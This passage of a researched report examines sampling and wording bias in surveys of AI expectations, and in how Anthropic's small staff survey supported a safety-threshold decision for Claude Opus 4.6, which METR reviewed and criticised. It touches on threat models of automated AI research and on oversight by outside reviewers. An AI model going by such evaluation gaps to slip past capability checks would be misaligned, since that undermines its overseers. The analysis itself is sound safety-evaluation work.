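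In reply to the critics, Grace first notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers wrote to people individually, sent many reminders and paid $50 for a completed survey, which gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to take part. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Few people can therefore have left because the survey asked about extinction.

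The organisers also checked who had replied. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher median risks, so their underrepresentation would make the published figure too low.

Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so it is unlikely that campaigners against AI risk produced the result by answering in large numbers.

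The check doesn't cover people who never replied. A researcher who has thought about extinction and considers it a silly distraction would not be in the low-interest group, and might also have ignored the email. In 2024, the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 included the consequences they expected from this kind of research among their reasons. Grace accepts that the organisers could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and measuring whether the answers change.

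A 15% response rate isn't unusual for such a survey. Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also recruited authors from leading conferences by email, without revealing the exact topic. Of the 9,407 people who received the invitation, 6.2% ended up in the sample. By these comparisons, AI Impacts did well at getting replies, but a normal response rate can still leave room for bias.

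Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 wave were coming soon. The 2023 figures are three years old, so LEAP gives a better picture of expert opinion in 2026.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events correctly. The organisers looked for experts at university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They selected 80 experts from hundreds of volunteers, and 32 of the 80 specialised in AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

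Recruiting through organisations devoted to existential risk may have raised the experts' figure. But superforecasters are also an unusual sample. They earned the title by accurately forecasting questions that were settled fairly quickly, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away.

By 2026 the difference had narrowed or reversed on several other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May. One of its questions used METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of 50%.

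| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI will probably complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts, and the public expected much slower progress towards eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next survey, which asked about a serious AI accident or attack. Superforecasters put a 70% chance on AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and experts put it at 62%. Neither group, then, is more worried than the other about every risk, though such an event would be far milder than extinction, so the result doesn't show that the superforecasters had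 changed their minds since the tournament.

Agreement between the groups does not show that their forecasts were accurate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The result had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and came within half an hour of the other two groups' forecasts, with more than seven months left.

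LEAP can also follow the same people over time. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's importance by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Because the comparison covers only people who answered both times, differences in who replied can't explain these changes.

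### Anthropic's staff and American adults

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent gap. It found that 91% of Anthropic's responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The 52-point difference is too large to be ordinary sampling error, but the two groups took slightly different surveys.

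*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes its methods. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults who had signed up for its online panel, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, education and other characteristics. Half answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled its own staff, received 1,334 responses from across its departments, and did not weight them.

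Adults could also answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out of the percentages. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If the same range applies to the Nobel question and the undecided adults count as not expecting a discovery, the 39% becomes 31% to 34%, and the gap widens to between 57 and 60 points. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, 44% expected a discovery, which would still leave a gap of 47 points.

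Several things could explain the gap, and the survey can't separate them. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company and to stay there. Staff also use AI more intensively and may know about models the public hasn't seen. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. AI is also good at much of the work a software company does. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of what they do now, compared with 5% of American workers, and both groups could be right about their own jobs.

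In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do rather than how the economy would respond. Researchers could learn how much of the disagreement comes from working at Anthropic by asking the same questions of programmers at companies that don't develop AI, or by surveying new employees before they join and again afterward.

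### When wording matters more than the sample

Survey results can also differ because the organisers asked different questions. AI Impacts tested this by randomly assigning respondents different versions of the same question, so a large difference between the answers must come from the question, not from who answered it.

One version asked when machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked when machines could do so for every occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts the year by which the chance reaches 50% at 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations, using the survey's original method of combining answers. The results differ by 63 years, although the questions sound nearly equivalent and a machine that can do every task should be able to do any job made up of those tasks. That difference is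 six times the widest gap between Müller and Bostrom's groups.

The organisers also asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a stated probability, and the other half what the probability would be after a stated number of years.

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until there is a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
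| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

When asked about tasks, respondents who supplied a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while those who supplied a probability put it 40 years away. The same survey could therefore be quoted accurately in support of an early or a late date. The organisers disclosed the results for both tasks and occupations, but Adamczewski found evidence that the earlier result, for tasks, has been reported far more widely than the later one, for occupations.

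Adamczewski combines the versions into one estimate, which gives a 50% chance of automation by 2073. That date depends on two judgement calls, weighting tasks and occupations equally and using the median of people's probabilities rather than the mean. The combined estimate also hides how much individuals disagree. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, so the median is a poor guide to what any one expert believes.

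Probabilities of rare events can be even more sensitive to how people are asked to express them. In a 2023 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace objects that this effect has been seen only once, and that the second set of answers isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who believes the chance is one in millions would also have typed 0% or 1% into the AI Impacts survey, not 5%. These are fair points, but they don't show that 5% is a measurement in the way a vaccination rate is.

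Different wording can also make surveys seem to agree. AI Impacts' 2047 is close to 2050, the median year for AGI that LEAP's experts gave in spring 2026. But LEAP asked about AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. That is easier in most respects than AI Impacts' target of doing every task better and more cheaply. A footnote in the institute's post gives a stricter definition, in which AI beats the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

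The 2050 date is also conditional, which a headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would omit. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 was the median year if they did. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median year gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in November 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* pointed out that the experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as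 the best match in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

A panelist's forecast of how the panel will answer can be very different from their own view of what will happen. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be what they would call rapid, but expects a third of their colleagues to call it moderate. Their correct answer is that 67% will choose "rapid". An answer of 23% can be read as the chance that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid", but not as the chance that rapid progress will happen.

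One of the report's authors defended presenting the results as probabilities that a scenario would be the "best match", and agreed to add that qualifier. By 2 December 2025 the institute had gone further and changed both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This error did not depend on who was on the panel.

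The post's first complaint was that respondents could not choose stagnation, because even the slow scenario included a great deal of progress, such as AI that could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Offering three ambitious futures might also lead people to think of fast progress as normal, an effect known as anchoring. The report's author replied that asking for the "best match" lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some people had made the opposite objection, that the slow scenario had already arrived.

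On software, the slow scenario no longer looks extreme now that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a week. But to find out whether the options influenced the answers, the institute would have to show randomly chosen panelists a different set of scenarios and compare the results. The author said LEAP was including tests of framing, and that the three-scenario question was only one of many kinds in the survey.

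### Do optimists become experts?

Even a survey with perfect wording and a 100% response rate could have a biased sampling frame. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field. Experts in the field would then predict earlier dates for AI advances than equally well-informed people who chose another career.

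Suppose half of all students think human-level AI is 20 years away and half think it is 60 years away, so the average forecast is 40 years. If the first half are three times as likely to become AI researchers, they will make up three-quarters of the field. The researchers' average forecast will then be 30 years, even if none of them learned anything relevant after joining. A survey of every researcher would have no sampling error and would still produce that average.

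In a collection of published predictions, AI Impacts found that AGI researchers' median forecast was about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. People outside AI gave still later forecasts, though the samples were small. Selection could produce these gaps, but so could the people closest to the work having seen something that others missed. AI Impacts therefore treats the gaps as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, and accepts that they don't prove any bias.

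Müller and Bostrom's results fit the argument that people who choose careers in AI expect AGI sooner, since their AGI group gave the earliest date. LEAP's results fit less well, because its superforecasters, who did not choose careers in AI, expected AGI slightly before its experts did. But those experts include many economists and policy researchers, so the people who build AI may expect AGI earlier than the experts' median.

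"Optimistic" here means expecting AI soon, which is different from expecting it to go well. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group expected AI early but was pessimistic about its effects, giving an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most cited authors. Pew's experts were much more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country. A survey that recruits from the field may therefore be biased on both timing and outcome, and not necessarily in the same direction.

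The problem is clearest when the subject itself is in dispute. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) recruited 67 people, partly through groups that study whether computers could have experiences of their own. The paper acknowledges that its sample probably contains too many people who find the idea plausible or important. People who think the idea is absurd are unlikely to spend a career on it, so they would rarely appear on a list of specialists. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* avoided this by surveying authors from general AI conferences by email, but most of them have no particular knowledge of consciousness.

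Every other sampling frame involves a similar trade-off. Conference authors understand how the models work, but few of them study unemployment or war. Economists know how slowly companies adopt new technology but may underestimate what the next model can do. Employees of an AI company may see that model first, but they chose to work there and gain if the company succeeds. With a rule such as "everyone who published at these six venues", organisers can't pick people because they agree with them, and outsiders can check the selection. The rule still favours people who publish over people who build products or write policy.

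An organiser can't avoid this by pooling everyone, because the pooled result depends on how many people come from each group. LEAP's 2025 wave had 97 people from think tanks and 63 computer scientists, and no fact about AI makes that ratio correct. If the organiser asks each group the same question and publishes the answers separately, readers can decide whose knowledge is relevant and see whether the choice of group changes the result.

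## Can a survey of a company's own staff support a safety decision?

An AI company's employees can be the obvious experts to ask about a new model because they use it first. Anthropic used a survey of 16 of its technical staff to support a safety decision, a much smaller group than the 1,334 employees it polled about their expectations of AI in general. For its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the 16 whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them first gave answers suggesting that it could. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 thought so. METR reviewed the evidence and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the survey added little support for that conclusion.

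### Why 16 answers carried so much weight

Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to meet a higher security standard and explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals.

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this ability out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be near the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model passed most of them. In one test, which involved making a piece of low-level code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. On a set of small research projects, the model scored 0.612,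 just above the cut-off of 0.6. It still failed a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

Because the model passed these tests, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it could do a researcher's job. Passing did not prove that it could, since the job includes vague projects that last for weeks. Anthropic therefore based its decision "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff". It also looked at how employees used Claude for coding and found what it called a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but a new researcher would have found straightforward.

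### How five became none

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Several of the five who gave the last two answers had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic therefore contacted all five, and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

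Anthropic disclosed all of this in the system card's section on the survey, although the card's summaries give the final result of 0 out of 16 without mentioning the follow-up. Anthropic also used the survey in its *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The report says that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and refers readers to the system card, but it does not mention the five first answers or the follow-up.

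METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations, and told it that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". METR considered the statement about "none of the participants" inaccurate and proposed saying instead that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

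| Detail | System card | Original Risk Report | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people first gave a different answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic followed up with those five | Yes | No | Yes |
| One of the five never answered directly | No | No | Yes |
| The lowest answer on offer was "below 50%" | No | No | Yes |
| How long each person had used the model | No | No | No |

METR published two versions of its review on 8 May. One reviewed the report as Anthropic had written it, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct the statement. METR advised readers to use the first.

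### What 16 answers can establish

If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff thought replacement was likely, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. A result of 0 out of 16 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of staff holding that view. This upper limit depends on how the five answers are counted.

| How the answers are counted | Yes answers | Compatible share of all technical staff |
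|---|---|---|
| After the follow-up, with the missing answer as a no | 0 of 16 | up to 17% |
| After the follow-up, without the missing answer | 0 of 15 | up to 18% |
| After the follow-up, with that person's first answer kept | 1 of 16 | up to 26% |
| First answers only | 5 of 16 | 11% to 59% |

Leaving out the missing answer barely changes the limit, but without the follow-up the share could be more than half.

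These percentages estimate the share of employees who would give a particular answer, not the probability that the model could replace a researcher. All the employees could be wrong. The estimates are also valid only if the respondents were selected at random, and Anthropic did not select them that way.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would be too many. It wrote that it would expect "many affirmative responses" from staff in most or all fields if a model had crossed the threshold. People could disagree about whether five yes answers out of 16 counts as many, and a limit set beforehand would have settled the question.

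### Following up with one side only

Checking that people have understood a question is sensible, but Anthropic checked only the answers that suggested more risk, so the check could lower the number of yes answers but never raise it.

Suppose 100 employees take a survey and one in ten ticks the wrong box, whatever their view. The organisers then talk to everyone who answered yes and correct every mistake they find.

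| Employees who really think yes | First count | After checking only the yes answers | After checking all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

When few people hold the view, most of the mistakes are wrong yes answers, so checking only the yes answers brings the count much closer to the truth. Anthropic's follow-up may well have improved its result in this way. When opinion is evenly split, the mistakes in the first count cancel out, and checking only one side makes the count less accurate. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by asking the other 11 people the same clarifying questions.

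The example covers only misunderstandings, but some of the five may have changed their minds. The other 11 were not prompted to reconsider, and a few of them might have become more optimistic about the model if they had been.

METR adds that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of what they said. It classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue.

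### Who the 16 were

Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. In a footnote, it argued that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people need substantial experience with a model to judge what it can do. Anthropic did not report how many people it invited or how it chose them from these groups. It did disclose in the Risk Report that people drew partly on experience with earlier versions of the model.

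The new sample probably changed the answers. The 16 respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic describes these estimates as more modest than those in its surveys of heavy users, even though it considered Opus 4.6 better than its predecessor in almost every case. The estimates are more likely to be lower because the respondents were less enthusiastic than because the model was less useful.

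A broad sample suits the question of whether the model could take over entry-level research throughout the company. It is less suited to predicting what three months of scaffolding work could achieve, which only a few specialists may be able to judge. In the code-speed test, the experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, from 190-fold to 427-fold. If one employee who answered yes knew how to build a similar scaffold for research projects, that answer should count for more than a dissenting one from a colleague who had never tried. METR especially doubted that people could judge the upper limit of a model they had not used much.

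### Faults that a better sample would not fix

METR also rated the small sample as a minor issue. It gave its more serious rating, "significant", to two problems that would have remained even if Anthropic had surveyed every employee.

One problem was that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen that answer, and the published result would still have been 0 out of 16. A 40% chance is far too high to support the conclusion that a catastrophic risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

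The other concern was calibration, or how well people's estimates match reality. METR's trial had found that programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so METR was sceptical of what employees say about AI's effect on their work. That trial tested early-2025 tools on a different question, so it doesn't show which way Anthropic's staff were wrong, if they were.

METR also criticised the wording, though it considered this a minor issue. The survey's title named the stricter safety level at stake, and its opening line said that staff's answers would be a main input into ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could reasonably infer which answer the company expected.

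Two of METR's objections were to the argument built on the survey. First, a model that can't replace a researcher might still speed up AI research dramatically, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Second, Anthropic had used the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in every other dangerous field, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

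### Why METR still agreed with Anthropic

METR accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Based on the Risk Report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The public use came after the release, so it could not have informed Anthropic's decision in February.

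Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its case was weak, calling the argument "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placing Opus 4.6 in "a gray zone". It also prepared the report on sabotage risk that it would have needed if the model had crossed the threshold, and the model already had the required level of security. A wrong answer from the survey would therefore have made little difference to the safeguards at release. The survey mattered more in the Risk Report, where Anthropic used the same 16 answers to support a much broader claim.

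In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the decision to go ahead based on a staff survey, but judged that other developers had worse systems for making such decisions. Anthropic also let METR publish its criticism. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto the review or remove sensitive passages, but METR reports that Anthropic did neither.

### What Anthropic did next

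In April, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people about its next, stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened before, but this time it published the answers without doing so.

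The first answers were almost the same in both surveys of Anthropic staff, at 31% and 28%. The apparent sharp shift in opinion between the published results, 0 out of 16 and 5 out of 18, comes from the follow-up. With samples this small, though, the true share could have risen or fallen considerably between the surveys.

Anthropic gave the second survey much less weight. It concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because of the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who relied on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It called the survey results "consistent with" the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos* that this was the wrong standard, and that a safety decision should depend on whether the results are inconsistent with the dangerous possibility. The results were consistent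 with that possibility too, because one person in 18 said it had already happened.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic argued that doubling each person's productivity would not be enough, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. By that reasoning, the median estimate in the Opus 4.6 survey, a 100% productivity gain, fell well short of the new threshold even if it was accurate.

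METR's advice could have had only a limited effect on the April survey. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March but did not publish its review until 8 May, and the sample grew by two people.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, again rates the risk from automated AI research as low. Its section on autonomy has headings for the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of acceleration, the trend in its capabilities and external testing, but none for a staff survey. METR, which had asked for more evidence of this kind, carried out external testing of the new model, and Anthropic describes the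 results as consistent with its own assessment.

The missing answer was found in May through a review of the company's argument about the model rather than a test of the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August Risk Report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

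## Do reporting standards fix the problem?

METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had agreed to an outside review. Few readers have that kind of access. A reporting standard, which is an agreed list of what every study must state about its methods, is a substitute. Medical researchers have had one for clinical trials since 1996, and pollsters and organisers of expert panels have their own. Studies of medical journals suggest that standards make reports somewhat more complete, mainly when somebody checks that authors have complied. There is little evidence that standards lead to better samples.

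### What other fields require

Researchers reporting medical trials follow CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Researchers must give the "Eligibility criteria for participants" and the places where the trial ran. For each group, they must report how many people they assigned, treated and analysed, with "losses and exclusions after randomisation, together with reasons". They must also describe the participants in a table and discuss how far the results generalise. A diagram shows the number of participants at each stage from enrolment to analysis.

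These rules would have required METR to count the tasks that programmers abandoned after random assignment in its second trial, and to explain why they were abandoned. The rules would not have revealed how many tasks the programmers withheld, because those tasks never entered the trial.

For surveys, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets stricter rules in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June. Researchers who release a result must define the population, name the list or panel they used and its supplier, and state whether each person on it had a known chance of selection. They must also describe how they contacted people, who was eligible and what they paid participants, even if they paid nothing. AAPOR's *Call for Comments* explains that researchers should state what they did not do, so that readers need not guess.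 Auditors of AI papers have this problem because, when a paper doesn't mention a step, they can't tell whether the researchers skipped it or just didn't report it.

AAPOR also requires researchers to disclose the exact wording of questions and response options, and to account for any data they excluded or replaced. If Anthropic had followed the code in its February Risk Report, readers would have seen that the most reassuring answer was "below 50%" and that the company had changed five answers after a follow-up. A link to the system card might not have been enough, because researchers must make a reasonable effort to spare readers from searching several documents. Members must also correct distortions of their findings, including those made by clients, which addresses some cases where a caveat is lost as people repeat a result.

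Online surveys also have a checklist, Gunther Eysenbach's 2004 Checklist for Reporting Results of Internet E-Surveys (CHERRIES). Authors who follow it state whether the survey was open to anyone or only to invited people, whether it used a convenience sample, and how they advertised it. They also report what share of visitors agreed to take part and what share of those finished. AI Impacts published similar figures, which helped address the suspicion that people had quit its survey when they saw a question about extinction.

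*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) sets out 35 reporting items for panels that try to reach agreement. Many of these panels use the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Authors must "Explain the criteria for panelist inclusion", justify the size of the panel and name whoever chose its members. The guidance on recruitment covers the number of invitations and whether panelists could suggest other members. Authors also report response rates for each round, incentives and conflicts of interest.

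Gattrell and colleagues used a Delphi panel to develop ACCORD and followed ACCORD's rules in reporting it. They invited 133 people, of whom 72 agreed to take part and 58, 54 and 51 completed the three rounds. Reporting only the 94% retention from the second round to the third would have left out that the third round had answers from 38% of the people invited. Gattrell and colleagues also disclose that 81% of first-round panelists lived in Europe or North America, and that the steering committee restored an item on patient involvement after it fell short of the panel's 80% threshold.

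ACCORD is for health research, but its items would suit forecasting panels such as LEAP. If a panel reported the number of invitations, readers could work out how many experts had declined before the first survey. They could also learn from the conflict-of-interest item how many panelists worked for AI companies or held shares in them.

### Did CONSORT change what authors reported?

The largest body of evidence comes from *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), which reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Of these evaluations, 29 allowed a comparison between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not. Trial reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. For example, reports in endorsing journals were 1.8 times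 as likely to explain adequately how researchers concealed the next patient's group from the staff enrolling patients.

Eligibility criteria were one of the two exceptions. Across six evaluations of 683 trials, reports in endorsing journals were 0.95 times as likely to describe them adequately, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.62. That range includes both a large improvement and a large decline, so the comparison doesn't show whether endorsement improved reporting of the item that matters most for selection.

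None of these evaluations was a randomised experiment, so endorsing journals may simply have had better editors or authors. Three of the review's five authors disclose that they led the CONSORT group. Hopewell and colleagues accept that this evidence cannot prove a causal effect. But even though they are experts in reporting, they cite the result of 25 out of 27 without mentioning that only five of the differences were significant.

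Before-and-after studies have the same difficulty showing cause. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* scored abstracts against the version of CONSORT written for abstracts. The average abstract covered 38.4% of the items before that version appeared and 45.4% afterwards. The later figure was almost the same in journals that endorsed the guideline (45.9%) as in those that did not (45.4%), so a general trend towards fuller reporting could explain much of the rise. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* found that diagrams of participant numbers became more common in a sample of 284 trials published between 1995 and 2010.

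Enforcing a reporting standard seems to matter more than endorsing it. *Editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines* (2013), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarizes a 2012 study of abstracts in five leading medical journals. According to that summary, the CONSORT guideline improved reporting where editors actively enforced it, but generally had little effect where journals published it without enforcement.

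### Reminders, checklists and expert checks

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence on enforcement. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed some peer reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to check the manuscript for each. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had a researcher with CONSORT expertise check eight items and send the authors specific requests.

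| Intervention | Papers analysed | Increase in share of items adequately reported | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding reviewers, for trial results | 243 | 2.7 points | −2.6 to 8.0 |
| Reminding reviewers, for trial plans | 178 | 0.5 points | −5.2 to 6.3 |
| Expert check of trial results | 24 | 18 points | 4 to 32 |

The expert check worked better, but the evidence for it comes from only 24 manuscripts at one journal. Six of them were rejected and never revised, so Blanco and colleagues assigned their final scores by a formula. Reporting improved most on how researchers had measured outcomes, concealed assignments, kept people unaware of the treatment and presented results. The experiment shows that a knowledgeable checker can get authors to add missing details, but none of the eight items was about eligibility, so it did not test whether this works for selection criteria.

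A completed checklist can give false reassurance if nobody checks it against the paper. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomly selected trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of the checklist, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six, only one paper fully matched its checklist. Twelve papers are too few for a reliable rate, but *Enhancing reporting through structure* similarly concludes from the wider literature that compulsory checklists have little effect because editors and reviewers often overlook them.

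### Better reports and better samples

Researchers can report their methods more completely without recruiting a better sample. Medical reviewers' ratings of trials can help distinguish better reporting from better methods. Reviewers rate each part of a trial's method as having a low, high or unclear risk of bias, and "unclear" usually means that the report lacks the necessary detail. Fewer unclear ratings therefore suggest better reporting, while fewer high ratings suggest better methods.

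*The effect of the CONSORT statement* found that, in trials published from 1967 to 2016, ratings of unclear risk of bias became slightly less common over successive versions of CONSORT. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* examined 4,715 trials from five decades and found no statistically significant fall in ratings of high risk for any part of the method. These results suggest that reporting can improve while methods stay much the same.

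That conclusion is tentative because the two studies cover different trials. Fuller reporting can also hide a real improvement in methods, because it can change a rating from unclear to high by revealing a fault that readers could not see before. The ratings cover things like random assignment and missing data, not whether the participants resembled the target population. None of the studies of CONSORT described here measured whether it made samples more representative.

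Reporting standards could plausibly improve sampling, because a company that knows it must publish its response rate has a reason to send more reminders or pay respondents more. But it could also comply by accurately describing the same convenience sample it would have used anyway.

### Selection details in medicine, sociology and Delphi studies

Established sciences often leave out selection details too. An appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, collects audits from many fields.

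| Detail | Papers audited | Share that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Target population, clearly enough to identify with confidence | 32 in sociology | 28% |
| Target population | 49 on strokes | 67% |
| Sampling frame | 49 on strokes | 84% |
| Eligibility criteria | 49 on strokes | 65% |
| Eligibility criteria | 152 on medical prediction models | 69% |
| Inclusion criteria | 100 on quality of life | 75% |
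| Comparison of people who consented with those who did not | 47 on strokes | 2% |

By this measure medicine is well ahead of language processing, where Mei and colleagues found that 14% of papers gave rules on who could take part. The comparison is rough because the auditors used different methods, and the stroke papers date from 1999 to 2003. A list of eligibility criteria may not be enough. Most of the stroke researchers described who could enter their study, but almost none showed how the people who agreed to enter differed from those who refused (last row).

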